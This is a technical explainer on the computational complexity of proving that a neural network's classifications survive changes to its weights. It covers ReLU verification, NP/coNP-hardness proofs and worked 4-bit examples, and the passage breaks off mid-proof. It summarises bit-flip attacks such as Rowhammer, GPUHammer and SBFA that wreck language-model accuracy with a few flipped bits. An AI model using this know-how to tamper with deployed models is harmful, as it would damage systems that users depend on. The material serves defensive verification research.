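# Verifying that a neural network keeps its classification when its weights are changed: complexity and methods

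## What do neural network verification and computational hardness mean?

A classification network assigns each input to a class by doing arithmetic with stored numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters, but a memory fault, an attacker or a compression step can later alter them, and the altered network may put the same input in a different class. Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a network has a stated property, for instance that such changes cannot alter its classification. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size, explains why these proofs can require so much computation. Most verification research keeps the parameters fixed and varies the input, and research on changed parameters takes its definitions and many of its methods from that work.

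### Networks, classes and margins

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number called a bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The weights and biases together are the parameters. The most common activation in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one by 0. If h₀ is the input vector, hidden layer k computes

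hₖ = ReLU(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where the matrix Wₖ holds the weights and the vector bₖ the biases. The output layer usually does the same without the ReLU.

A classifier has one output per class, and the class of an input is the position of the largest output. When outputs tie for largest, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, chooses the smallest position. The margin is the largest output minus the second largest.

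A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to compute by hand. Let all biases be 0, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₁ = h₁, y₂ = 2h₂.

For the input (2, 1), the hidden units give 3 and 1, so the outputs are 3 and 2. The class is 1, with a margin of 1. If the stored weight 2 changed to 4, the second output would rise to 4 and the class would become 2, although the input is the same.

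### Input robustness and what a verifier returns

Input robustness means that a network assigns the same class g to every input x in a region R. The region is typically a box around one known input, in which each coordinate may change by at most some radius ε. Weight robustness similarly requires the class to stay the same under all admissible changes to the parameters.

A single input in R with a different class, called a counterexample, refutes the claim. Sampling cannot prove the claim because R contains infinitely many points, so a verifier reasons about the region as a whole. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the property as a set of inequalities, y_g − y_j ≥ 0 for every class j and every x in R, and let a verifier return true, false or unknown.

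A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Szász and colleagues instead define a complete verifier as one that returns true whenever the property is true. Under that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns true when it finds none is complete, but it is not sound because it can miss counterexamples. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute correct but loose bounds on the outputs, and return unknown when the bounds do not show whether the property holds.

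The false certificate is much the worse of the two failures. The scoring of the annual verification competition reflects this, giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for unknown or a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Even so, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result in the main track that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result, and Agate, an early implementation, had 955. Even when an algorithm has been proved sound, the program that implements it can have bugs.

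### One linear program for each activation pattern

Each unit in a ReLU network is either on, passing its total through, or off, giving 0. An activation pattern records which units are on and which are off. Fixing the pattern makes the whole network linear. A unit that is on has the constraints z ≥ 0 and h = z, and a unit that is off has z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Together with the inequalities that describe R, these constraints turn the search for a counterexample with that pattern into a linear program, the problem of minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Here the expression is y_g − y_j, and if its minimum is negative, the solution is a counterexample. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

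In the two-unit network, the box of radius 1 around (2, 1) contains the points with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 2. There are four patterns.

| h₁ | h₂ | Condition on the input | y₁ − y₂ | Smallest value in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂ | 3x₂ − x₁ | −3, at (3, 0) |
| on | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on or off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | – | no such input |

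The first row contains a counterexample. At (3, 0) the outputs are 3 and 6, so the class is 2. With radius 0.2, both units stay on throughout the box, so a single linear program suffices. Its minimum is 0.2, so the network is robust within that box.

A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. A mixed-integer linear program encodes them all in one problem by giving each unit a 0-or-1 variable that selects which of its two sets of constraints applies. This is often useful, but the solver still has to account for the combinations.

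### Decision problems and complexity classes

Complexity theory deals with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about a finite description such as a formula or a network with rational parameters. The size of an instance is the number of bits in its description. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm always answers in time polynomial in that size. One example is deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a common solution.

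NP asks for less. Every yes-answer must have a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, but finding the certificate may be as slow as it likes. The standard example is 3SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining up to three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. For

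(p or not q or r) and (not p or not r)

the assignment p true, q false, r false is a certificate. In coNP it is the no-answers that have certificates. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" belongs to coNP, since one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a comparably short proof of yes that works for all formulas.

A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B quickly translates each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so B is at least as hard as A. For example, the clause (p or not q or r) becomes the inequality p + (1 − q) + r ≥ 1 over variables that can only be 0 or 1, and translating every clause this way reduces 3SAT to mixed-integer linear programming. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) defines a problem as complete for a class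 if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. 3SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the open P versus NP question, and most researchers expect that none does.

Some questions need one "exists" followed by one "for all", and these form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A simple example is whether there is a value of u that makes the formula (u or v) true for every value of v. Setting u to true works. The value of u is short, but checking it means answering a "for all" question, which already has the difficulty of coNP. Wurm's example from security is a backdoor trigger, where the question is whether a patch exists such that every image carrying it is assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

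The last class, the existential theory of the reals or ∃R, concerns whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The system x·x = 2, x > 0 has the solution √2, but its decimal expansion never ends, so the expansion cannot serve as a certificate. Whole-number solutions can also be too long to serve as certificates. In the system x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁·x₁, x₃ = x₂·x₂ and so on, the length of the number roughly doubles at every step, so the solution to n equations has more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ bits.

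Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, show that ∃R contains NP by writing a formula such as the one above over the reals: (p = 1 or q = 0 or r = 1) and (p = 0 or r = 0). PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, contains ∃R. NP and ∃R might be equal, though Schaefer and colleagues report that this is usually considered unlikely. *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) describes ∃R's exact position as wide open.

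In neural network verification, the form of the constraints depends on whether unknowns multiply each other. When only the input is unknown, it is multiplied by known weights, so the constraints stay linear within each activation pattern. Unknown weights multiply unknown unit values, which makes the constraints polynomial.

### Why reachability is NP-complete and robustness coNP-complete

When the weights are fixed, the basic verification problem is reachability. Given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its input and on its output, does some permitted input produce a permitted output? Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, correctly stated that this problem is NP-complete, but their proof had two gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2021) closed them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

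One gap was in the argument that reachability is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but they put no limit on how many digits its real numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU unit and can be checked by solving one linear program. Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the on-off choices of the ReLU units, not from the continuum of inputs. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, reachability is in P, however many inputs there are.

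The other gap was in the reduction from 3SAT. The idea is to build a network that evaluates a formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x. A clause with literals q₁, q₂, q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A final unit adds up the clause values, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. For the two-clause formula above, the input p = 1, q = 0, r = 0 makes both clause values 1 and the sum 2, as required.

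This works as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts ½ as well. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values with an extra component that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, together with the requirement that the result lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 2ε gives exactly 0 and so passes the test. Their replacement,

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

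equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Verification remains hard even for simple networks, including those with one hidden layer and one output. In the extended version of *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) show that it also remains hard when every parameter is zero, a single fixed negative value or a single fixed positive value. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-hardness for ReLU networks only four units wide.

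Input robustness fails exactly when some input in the region reaches a wrong class, so a failure has the same certificate as reachability, the activation pattern, plus the index of the winning class. This puts robustness in coNP. Robustness questions are a special kind of reachability question, so the hardness of reachability does not by itself imply that robustness is hard. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows hardness through a chain of reductions and concludes that robustness for ReLU networks on boxes is coNP-complete.

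A network from Wurm's 2026 paper gives a shorter proof that verification is hard. For a formula with m clauses, the network's output on a 0/1 input is the number of satisfied clauses, and no real input scores higher than the 0/1 input it rounds to. The output is 0 at the midpoint, where every coordinate is ½. If we add a second output that is always m − ½, the second output is larger at the midpoint, and it is larger everywhere in the surrounding box of radius ½ exactly when no assignment satisfies all m clauses. A robustness verifier that was both complete and fast on every instance could therefore decide satisfiability quickly.

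The hardness depends on the ReLU. If every unit passes its total on unchanged, the whole network is linear, and Wurm shows that the same robustness question is then in P.

### Worst-case hardness and practical instances

Completeness results concern the worst case. Unless P equals NP, every algorithm for these problems is slow on some instances, but the results don't show how often those instances occur. Katz and colleagues ran their Reluplex verifier on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. One property they checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Proving it for 42 networks took about 52,000 case splits and just under eight hours in total. Splitting on about a tenth of the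 units was often enough to settle all the others. For a different property, the program did not finish on 4 of the 45 networks within the time allowed. Running time also depends heavily on the size of the region. Around one test input, proving robustness took 6 seconds for radius 0.01 and four hours for radius 0.1.

Tools have improved since. The 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances in the main track. But a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues also report 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 undecided, and the undecided share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network.

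*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that no general algorithm can substantially improve on how the running time of brute-force enumeration depends on the number of inputs. It concludes that reasonable running times require heuristics or networks designed for easy verification.

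## Which weight changes are allowed, and what has to be proved about them?

A proof of weight robustness always covers a stated set of weight changes, because unlimited changes could make any network misclassify. The appropriate set depends on what errors can occur in the stored weights.

### How stored parameters change

Computers store parameters as bits in memory, and physical disturbances can flip these bits. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists radiation, voltage noise and ageing among the causes, and says that energy-saving measures such as lower voltages and limited error protection make flips more likely. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) says that satellites are especially prone to bit flips because of radiation.

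Attackers can also cause flips on purpose. The best-known technique, Rowhammer, accesses some rows of memory cells so often that it can electrically disturb the cells in neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated it for the first time on a discrete graphics card, assuming that error correction was off. They produced eight flips in the card's memory, and a single flip was enough to cause accuracy drops of 56% to 80% in five image classifiers. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, instead consider an attacker who edits the model file before anyone loads it. This attacker needs no hardware fault and can change many weights at once.

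Some changes involve neither a fault nor an attacker. Analog hardware represents a weight by a physical quantity, and no two devices are alike, so every weight is slightly wrong. Wurm treats both this variation and the rounding errors of quantisation as parameter faults. Quantisation replaces each weight by the nearest multiple of a step size, which moves it by at most half a step. Pruning, another form of compression, sets some weights to zero. After quantisation or pruning, unlike in the other cases, the owner knows the resulting weights and can verify the compressed network as a new nominal network. A set of admissible changes is useful when the compressed version does not exist yet, or when one proof should cover several versions.

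### What bit-flip attacks have achieved

Recent attacks on language models need very few bit flips. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters for single bits that do damage when flipped. They considered only flips that kept the weight within the existing range of its layer, so a check for extreme values would not detect them. With 16-bit floating-point weights, one flip cut each model's accuracy from 53–77% to 0% on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. With 8-bit integer weights, one flip pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test.

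Some models are much more vulnerable to single-bit flips than others. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) took methods designed to choose groups of bits and flipped each chosen bit on its own. Of the 64 bits that one method chose in Mistral-7B, 62 each cut the model's accuracy by at least half. None of the 64 bits that the same method chose in Gemma-2-2B cut accuracy by even a tenth, though another method found three that cut it by half or more.

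The damage from a bit flip also depends on where it lands. Quantised networks usually keep a small share of their parameters, such as biases, at higher precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single random bits in the image classifier ResNet18. The median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points for flips in the high-precision part and zero for flips in the 8-bit part. When they assumed that every flip could be placed in the high-precision part, they reduced five image classifiers, a classifier of spoken commands and four language models to random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

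Flips spread at random over all the bits are far less harmful. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) puts the share of vulnerable bits below 0.01%. Still, in 26 of 500 trials reported in *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random flips at a rate of 3 per 10,000 bits made a small language model, OPT-125M, fail catastrophically. In representative cases, one of the flipped bits was enough to reproduce the failure.

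These figures show why random testing is a poor substitute for proof. If one bit in 10,000 is damaging, a test of 1,000 random flips misses every damaging bit about 90% of the time. Directed searches do much better, but they examine only the most promising candidates, so failing to find a damaging bit doesn't prove that none exists.

### Two's complement and a 4-bit example

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that store every weight and bias as a Q-bit integer. Each layer has a step size Δ, which is its largest absolute parameter value divided by 2^(Q−1) − 1. The network stores each parameter divided by Δ and rounded to an integer, then multiplies that integer by Δ when it computes.

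The integers are in two's complement, the usual format for signed numbers, in which the leading bit counts negatively. Four bits b₃b₂b₁b₀ stand for

−8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀,

so 1111 is −1 and 0111 is 7. In general the leading bit contributes −2^(Q−1), and the bits after it contribute 2^(Q−2), 2^(Q−3) and so on down to 1. (The formula printed by Zhang and colleagues omits the second-highest bit, but their examples include it.) A single flip therefore moves a weight by at most 2^(Q−1)Δ, which is only slightly more than the largest absolute value in the layer. Floating-point formats have no such limit. In an example from Guo and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit 0.5 gives 32,768.

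Zhang and colleagues illustrate a bit flip on a network with Q = 4, two inputs and two hidden units. All biases are 0, and after quantisation the network is

h₁ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂), h₂ = ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂),

y₁ = −h₁, y₂ = (6/7)h₁ − (1/7)h₂.

The output layer has step size 1/7, so memory holds the weight −1/7 as −1, or 1111 in binary. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units give 0 and 1, and the outputs are 0 and −0.14, which means class 1. Flipping the sign bit turns 1111 into 0111, which is 7, so the weight becomes 1. The outputs are then 0 and 1, which means class 2. Flipping any one of the other three bits instead gives a stored value of −5, −3 or −2, so the second output stays negative and the class does not change.

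The network has eight weights and four biases, each stored in four bits, so 48 single-bit flips are possible. Five of them change the class of (1, 1), and all five are in the output layer.

| Parameter | Stored value before | Stored value after | Outputs on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from h₂ to y₂ | −1 (1111) | 7 (0111) | 0 and 1 |
| Weight from h₂ to y₁ | 0 (0000) | −8 (1000) | −1.14 and −0.14 |
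| Bias of y₁ | 0 (0000) | −8 (1000) | −1.14 and −0.14 |
| Bias of y₂ | 0 (0000) | 4 (0100) | 0 and 0.43 |
| Bias of y₂ | 0 (0000) | 2 (0010) | 0 and 0.14 |

Flipping the sign bit always causes the largest change, but not always the most harmful one. In the bias of y₂, that flip lowers the output of the wrong class, which is harmless, while two smaller flips raise that output enough to change the classification.

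### Bit-flip budgets

The most direct way to describe an attacker is to count flips. Zhang and colleagues allow changes to any m parameters, with at most n flipped bits in each. An attack vector ρ lists the chosen parameters and the bit positions to flip, and N^ρ denotes the resulting network. For a condition φ on the input and a condition ψ on the output, the network is bit-flip tolerant if

φ(x) implies ψ(N^ρ(x)), for every input x and every permitted attack vector ρ.

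For classification, φ(x) means that x lies in a region R, and ψ means that the class is g. The 4-bit network fails this test for m = n = 1 whenever R contains (1, 1).

Zhang and colleagues set m = 1 by default. They argue that existing tools can typically induce only one flip, and that flipping several chosen bits is very slow and rarely succeeds. Some evidence suggests that this limit is too low. *BARE-AI* (2026) includes clusters and bursts of flips across adjacent memory locations in its fault model. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated hardware defects in a data-centre GPU and found that fewer than 40% of bit-flip events involved a single bit, although these errors were in computed results, not stored weights.

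Zhang and colleagues also exclude attackers who can write to memory directly. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes newer GPU attacks that give the attacker control of the whole machine. A guarantee that holds for only a small number of bit flips does not cover such an attacker.

The definition gives biases the same Q bits as weights, but common software stores biases at higher precision. A proof for the uniform Q-bit network therefore does not cover flips in the extra bits, and Abumandour and colleagues found the worst damage in the biases.

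### Weight boxes and norm balls

Analog variation affects all the weights at once, each by a small amount, and a count of flips describes it badly. A weight box gives every parameter its own interval. With nominal values θ₁, …, θ_P and tolerances δ₁, …, δ_P, it is the set

[θ₁ − δ₁, θ₁ + δ₁] × … × [θ_P − δ_P, θ_P + δ_P].

Setting δ_p = 0 keeps parameter p exact. Wurm's definition keeps all biases exact, but this doesn't make it less general, because a bias is the same as a weight on an input that always equals 1.

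A box can also cover bit flips. Flipping one bit turns the stored −1 into 7, −5, −3 or −2, so the interval from −5 to 7 contains every possible result. Zhang and colleagues' verifier uses intervals of this kind. A proof for the interval holds for all the flips, but a counterexample may be spurious because the interval also contains values, such as 6, that no single flip produces.

Norm balls limit the overall size of the change instead. If d is the vector of differences from the nominal parameters, the usual measures are:

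- L∞, the largest absolute difference. The limit L∞ ≤ ε is a weight box with every tolerance equal to ε.
- L₂, the square root of the sum of squared differences. In a layer of a million weights, the limit L₂ ≤ 1 lets one weight move by 1 or all of them by 0.001.
- L₀, the number of parameters that change, by any amount. The m in a bit-flip budget is a limit of this type, combined with a finite list of new values.

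A limit can apply to all the parameters together or to each layer separately. For L∞ the two are the same, since each parameter has its own interval either way. For L₂ and L₀, separate limits of the same size are more permissive, because every layer can change by the full limit. Duan and colleagues sort parameter attacks into sparse ones with an L₀ limit, continuous ones with an L₂ or L∞ limit, and structured ones that alter whole channels or layers in a coordinated way. They say that random noise under a norm limit imitates quantisation errors or hardware faults.

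### Shared weights

A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights at every position of an image. If the grid moves over 32 × 32 positions, each stored weight acts on about a thousand connections, and a memory fault in that weight changes them all in the same way. Wurm's description of a network therefore includes a map that assigns a stored parameter to every connection. The sharing degree is the largest number of connections assigned to one parameter.

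For example, suppose an output w·x₁ − w·x₂ uses one stored weight w twice, and w can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0 whatever w is. A verifier that treats the two uses as separate weights has to allow for outputs from −0.2 to 0.2. This is sound but pessimistic, because it includes changes that no fault in the shared weight can cause. Letting only one of the two connections change would be worse, because the set of allowed changes would then exclude the real fault, which changes both.

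### Three questions with different quantifiers

Fixing the admissible set P still leaves several things one might want to prove. Below, c(p, x) denotes the class that the network with parameters p assigns to input x.

- **One input:** ∀p ∈ P: c(p, x₀) = g. No admissible change alters the class of the input x₀.
- **A whole region:** ∀p ∈ P ∀x ∈ R: c(p, x) = g. No admissible change produces a wrong class anywhere in R.
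- **A common failure:** ∃p ∈ P ∀x ∈ R: c(p, x) ≠ g. A single admissible change makes every input in R go wrong.

The 4-bit network shows how much these differ. Let R be the square of inputs with both coordinates between 0 and 1. The nominal network assigns class 1 throughout R, because h₁ is always 0 there and y₂ is never positive. Flipping the sign bit of the weight −0.7 changes its stored value from −7 to 1, and the first hidden unit becomes ReLU(0.1x₁ − 0.3x₂). At (1, 1) this unit still gives 0, so a check at that input alone would find no change in class. At (1, 0) it gives 0.1, the outputs become −0.1 and 0.04, and the class changes to 2.

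The flip that raises the stored bias of y₂ from 0 to 4 is a common failure because it moves every input to class 2. After the flip, y₂ is at least 3/7 on the whole square, while y₁ is still 0.

If P contains only the nominal parameters, the whole-region question becomes

∀x ∈ R: c(θ, x) = g,

which is input robustness. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same special case by setting m = n = 0. If R contains just one point, the whole-region question becomes the one-input question instead.

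A "no" to the common-failure question is weak reassurance. It means that no single weight change makes the network misclassify every input in R, but each input might still have its own damaging change (∀x ∈ R ∃p ∈ P: c(p, x) ≠ g). In practice, attackers rarely need every input to fail. A more realistic question is whether one change can make the network misclassify at least k inputs in a finite test set. The accuracy figures reported for attacks are answers to questions of this type.

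### The right class, the nominal class and average accuracy

The class g in these formulas can be either the true label of the input or the class that the nominal network assigns. These are the same when the nominal network is correct. When it is wrong and g is the class it assigns, a proof that the class never changes shows that the error persists under every allowed weight change, and a weight change that corrects the error counts as a violation.

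For regions there is a further choice. One can require the same class g at every point, or only that the changed network agree with the nominal one:

∀p ∈ P ∀x ∈ R: c(p, x) = c(θ, x).

This second requirement makes sense even when R contains inputs of several classes. It doesn't generalise input robustness, though, because every network satisfies it when no weight changes are allowed.

Average accuracy is the share of inputs, drawn from some distribution, that receive their true label. It can stay high while individual classifications change. Yan and colleagues describe targeted attacks, which alter the predictions for selected inputs and keep the others correct. Wang and colleagues found at least 14 single bit flips that each reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy by less than a tenth of its original value, yet made the model give the same output for more than half of the questions.

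In *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Wang and Gao (2022) describe an attack that searches a weight box for parameters that keep the labels of ordinary inputs but make the network less robust, so that small input changes can cause misclassification. In one experiment, they took 100 images that a VGG19 classifier labelled correctly and for which a standard search had found no misclassified image within a small distance. They attacked the network separately for each image. Even at the smallest of the five perturbation sizes they tried, all 100 images kept their correct label and none remained robust.

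One of their existence proofs shows how this is possible. Let x₀ be the input, and let v be a direction at right angles to it, so that v·x₀ = 0. Adding γv to the weights w of a first-layer unit leaves its total at x₀ unchanged, since (w + γv)·x₀ = w·x₀. At the nearby input x₀ + εv, the total shifts by εγ‖v‖², where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v. For n inputs, v can be chosen with entries no larger than 1 in absolute value and ‖v‖² at least n − 1. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 input values, changing each weight by at most 0.01 and each input value by at most 8/255 can therefore shift the unit's total by almost 1. A one-input proof at x₀ cannot exclude such a weight change, because the class of x₀ stays the same. The whole-region question covers it if R contains the nearby input.

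## Why is the problem NP-complete when weights can take finitely many values?

A bit flip replaces a stored weight with one of finitely many other values. Zhang and colleagues state in their Theorem 3.2 that deciding whether a network is bit-flip tolerant is NP-complete. This is almost right, but tolerance means that no flip breaks the property, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Deciding whether some flip breaks the property is NP-complete. The published proof also needs small repairs, which help show where the difficulty comes from.

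### The published proof

With the conditions φ and ψ and the budgets m and n as before, the argument that tolerance is in NP has four steps:

1. Guess an input x and an attack vector ρ that changes at most m parameters.
2. Build the attacked network N^ρ.
3. Compute its output N^ρ(x).
4. Accept if φ(x) and ψ(N^ρ(x)) both hold.

To prove hardness, Zhang and colleagues reduce ordinary verification, in which no weight changes, to a question about tolerance. The new network N′ consists of several copies of N. All copies share the same input, each has its own outputs, and the connections between copies have weight 0. The output condition ψ′ holds when at least one copy satisfies ψ.

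If N satisfies the property for every input, an attacker may damage some copies, but ψ′ still holds as long as one copy stays intact. If N violates the property at some input x, every copy violates it at x, and ψ′ fails even with no flips. So N′ is tolerant exactly when N has the original property.

### A short proof exists for violations

Step 4 is wrong because it checks for a good output on only one pair of input and attack, while tolerance requires a good output for every input and every attack. In the 4-bit network above, the input (1, 1) keeps its class after 43 of the 48 single flips. The four steps would accept any of those 43 guesses, although the network is not tolerant.

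The check should be that φ(x) holds and ψ(N^ρ(x)) fails. An accepted guess is then a counterexample, so deciding whether a violation exists is in NP. Deciding tolerance, which means that no violation exists, is the complementary problem and is in coNP.

Tolerance with m = 0 is input robustness, which is coNP-complete. If tolerance were also in NP, as stated in the theorem, then NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect. Anyone who finds a damaging flip can demonstrate it quickly, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof of tolerance for every tolerant network.

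### Guess the activation pattern, not the input

Step 1 has the same flaw as the proof by Katz and colleagues for fixed weights: the guessed input may need too many digits. The repair by Sälzer and Lange carries over to bit flips. The certificate for a violation now has three parts:

- the changed parameters and the flipped bits in each,
- the activation pattern of the attacked network,
- the class that beats the required class g or, for a general ψ made of linear inequalities, the inequality that fails.

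In a network with K parameters of Q bits each, the first part takes roughly m(log₂ K + Q) bits. Once the flips are known, every weight is known, so the check is a single linear program over x, as it is for a network with fixed weights.

The 4-bit network gives a small example on the unit square, where the required class is 1. One certificate names the sign-bit flip described earlier, which turns the weight −0.7 into 0.1, together with the pattern "both hidden units on" and class 2. The linear program is to maximise

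y₂ − y₁ = (x₁ − 4.6x₂)/7

over the square, with the constraints 0.1x₁ − 0.3x₂ ≥ 0 and 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ ≥ 0 that keep both units on. The maximum is 1/7, at (1, 0). It is positive, so the violation is real. The certificate itself never mentions (1, 0); the linear program finds it.

If a linear program has a solution, it has one with a polynomial number of digits. So whenever a counterexample input exists, a short one exists too, and Step 1 could have guessed it. But the proof that a short one exists uses the activation pattern.

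Guessing the flips first matters because it turns the unknown weights into constants, leaving a formula that adds real numbers but never multiplies two unknowns. Wurm observes that certificates of this type all follow from a theorem about such formulas that Sontag proved in 1985. When weights in all layers range over intervals, there is no finite list of values to guess from, and the next section shows how this changes the problem.

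### How many copies the hardness proof needs

The published reduction uses n + 1 copies of the network, where n is the number of flips per parameter. It should use m + 1, where m is the number of parameters the attacker can change. For example, if m = 2 and n = 1, the published construction has two copies and an attacker can put one flip into each, so N′ may fail even though N has the property. With the default budget m = n = 1, both formulas give two copies, so the mistake has no effect.

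We can show that m + 1 copies are enough by assigning each parameter to the copy that contains the unit it feeds. This includes the zero weights between copies. If the attacker flips a zero weight leading from copy 1 into copy 2, only copy 2 changes. So m changed parameters affect at most m copies, and at least one copy still computes exactly what N computes.

The proof also doesn't show that quantisation preserves the hard networks, since ordinary verification allows any rational weights. But Sälzer and Lange had already shown that verification stays hard when every parameter is −1, 0 or 1, and the quantisation scheme of Zhang and colleagues stores these three values without error.

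For a fixed budget of one or more parameters, the reduction proves hardness for general output conditions, but not directly for the requirement that the class stay g, because the condition "at least one copy satisfies ψ" is not a statement about which output is largest. If the budgets are part of the instance, hardness also holds for the classification requirement, since an instance may set m = 0.

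### One input and a few changeable weights

In the reduction so far, all the difficulty comes from the input region. The reduction uses no flips, so it doesn't show how much difficulty the weight changes add. To find out, we can fix the input and vary only the weights.

| Input | Changeable parameters | Finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Region | None | NP-complete |
| Region | At most m, for a constant m | NP-complete for general output conditions |
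| One point | At most m, for constant m and n | Polynomial time |
| One point | No constant limit | NP-complete |

The third row follows from counting. Zhang and colleagues give the number of attack vectors that change exactly m of K parameters as

C(K, m) × (C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n))^m,

where C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from K. For the 4-bit network with m = n = 1, this is 12 × 4 = 48. With m = 2 it is already 66 × 16 = 1,056. If m and n are constants, the number grows only polynomially with the size of the network. For a single input, each attacked network takes one ordinary evaluation, so trying them all takes polynomial time.

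A polynomial-time check can still be slow, because m appears in the exponent. A network with a million 8-bit parameters has 8 million possible single-bit flips. At a thousand evaluations per second, testing them all on one input takes a little over two hours. There are about 3.2 × 10¹³ pairs of flips in different parameters, and testing those at the same speed takes about a thousand years.

The limit on n matters as well. If an attacker can flip every bit of a parameter, that parameter has 2^Q − 1 possible new values, although it takes only Q bits to write down. For 8-bit weights this is just 255, so in practice the point is harmless. But if Q can grow, a single weight can hold a truth value for each variable of a formula, one per bit, and ReLU units can read the bits out again. For a whole number s from 0 to 7,

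ReLU(s − 3) − ReLU(s − 4)

is the leading bit: 1 if s is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting four times this bit from s and repeating the step with smaller thresholds gives the other two bits. The rest of the network can then evaluate the formula, so with unlimited precision even one changeable weight makes the problem hard.

### One input and many changeable weights

If v weights can each take two values, there are 2^v possible networks. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm might not need to try them all. We can prove hardness with a reduction from 3SAT, most of which is already in the clause-counting network of Wurm's Lemma 2.5. The adaptation below, which is not in Wurm's paper, supplies the truth values as weights instead of inputs.

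Suppose the formula has v variables and k clauses. For each variable a, the network has a number z_a, and ReLU units compute a value for a and a value for its negation:

t(a) = 2 ReLU(z_a − ½) − 2 ReLU(z_a − 1),

t(not a) = 2 ReLU(½ − z_a) − 2 ReLU(−z_a).

The first is 0 up to z_a = ½, rises to 1 at z_a = 1 and stays there. The second is 1 for z_a ≤ 0, falls to 0 at z_a = ½ and stays there. For each clause, let s be the sum of the values of its literals. The clause value is

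ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1),

which equals s up to 1 and never exceeds 1. The output M is the sum of the clause values. If every z_a is 0 or 1, then M is the number of satisfied clauses. The whole network needs 4v + 2k + 1 units after the z_a.

In the adapted version, the only input is the constant 1. For each variable a, a weight w_a connects this input to a unit with bias 0, which gives

z_a = ReLU(w_a · 1).

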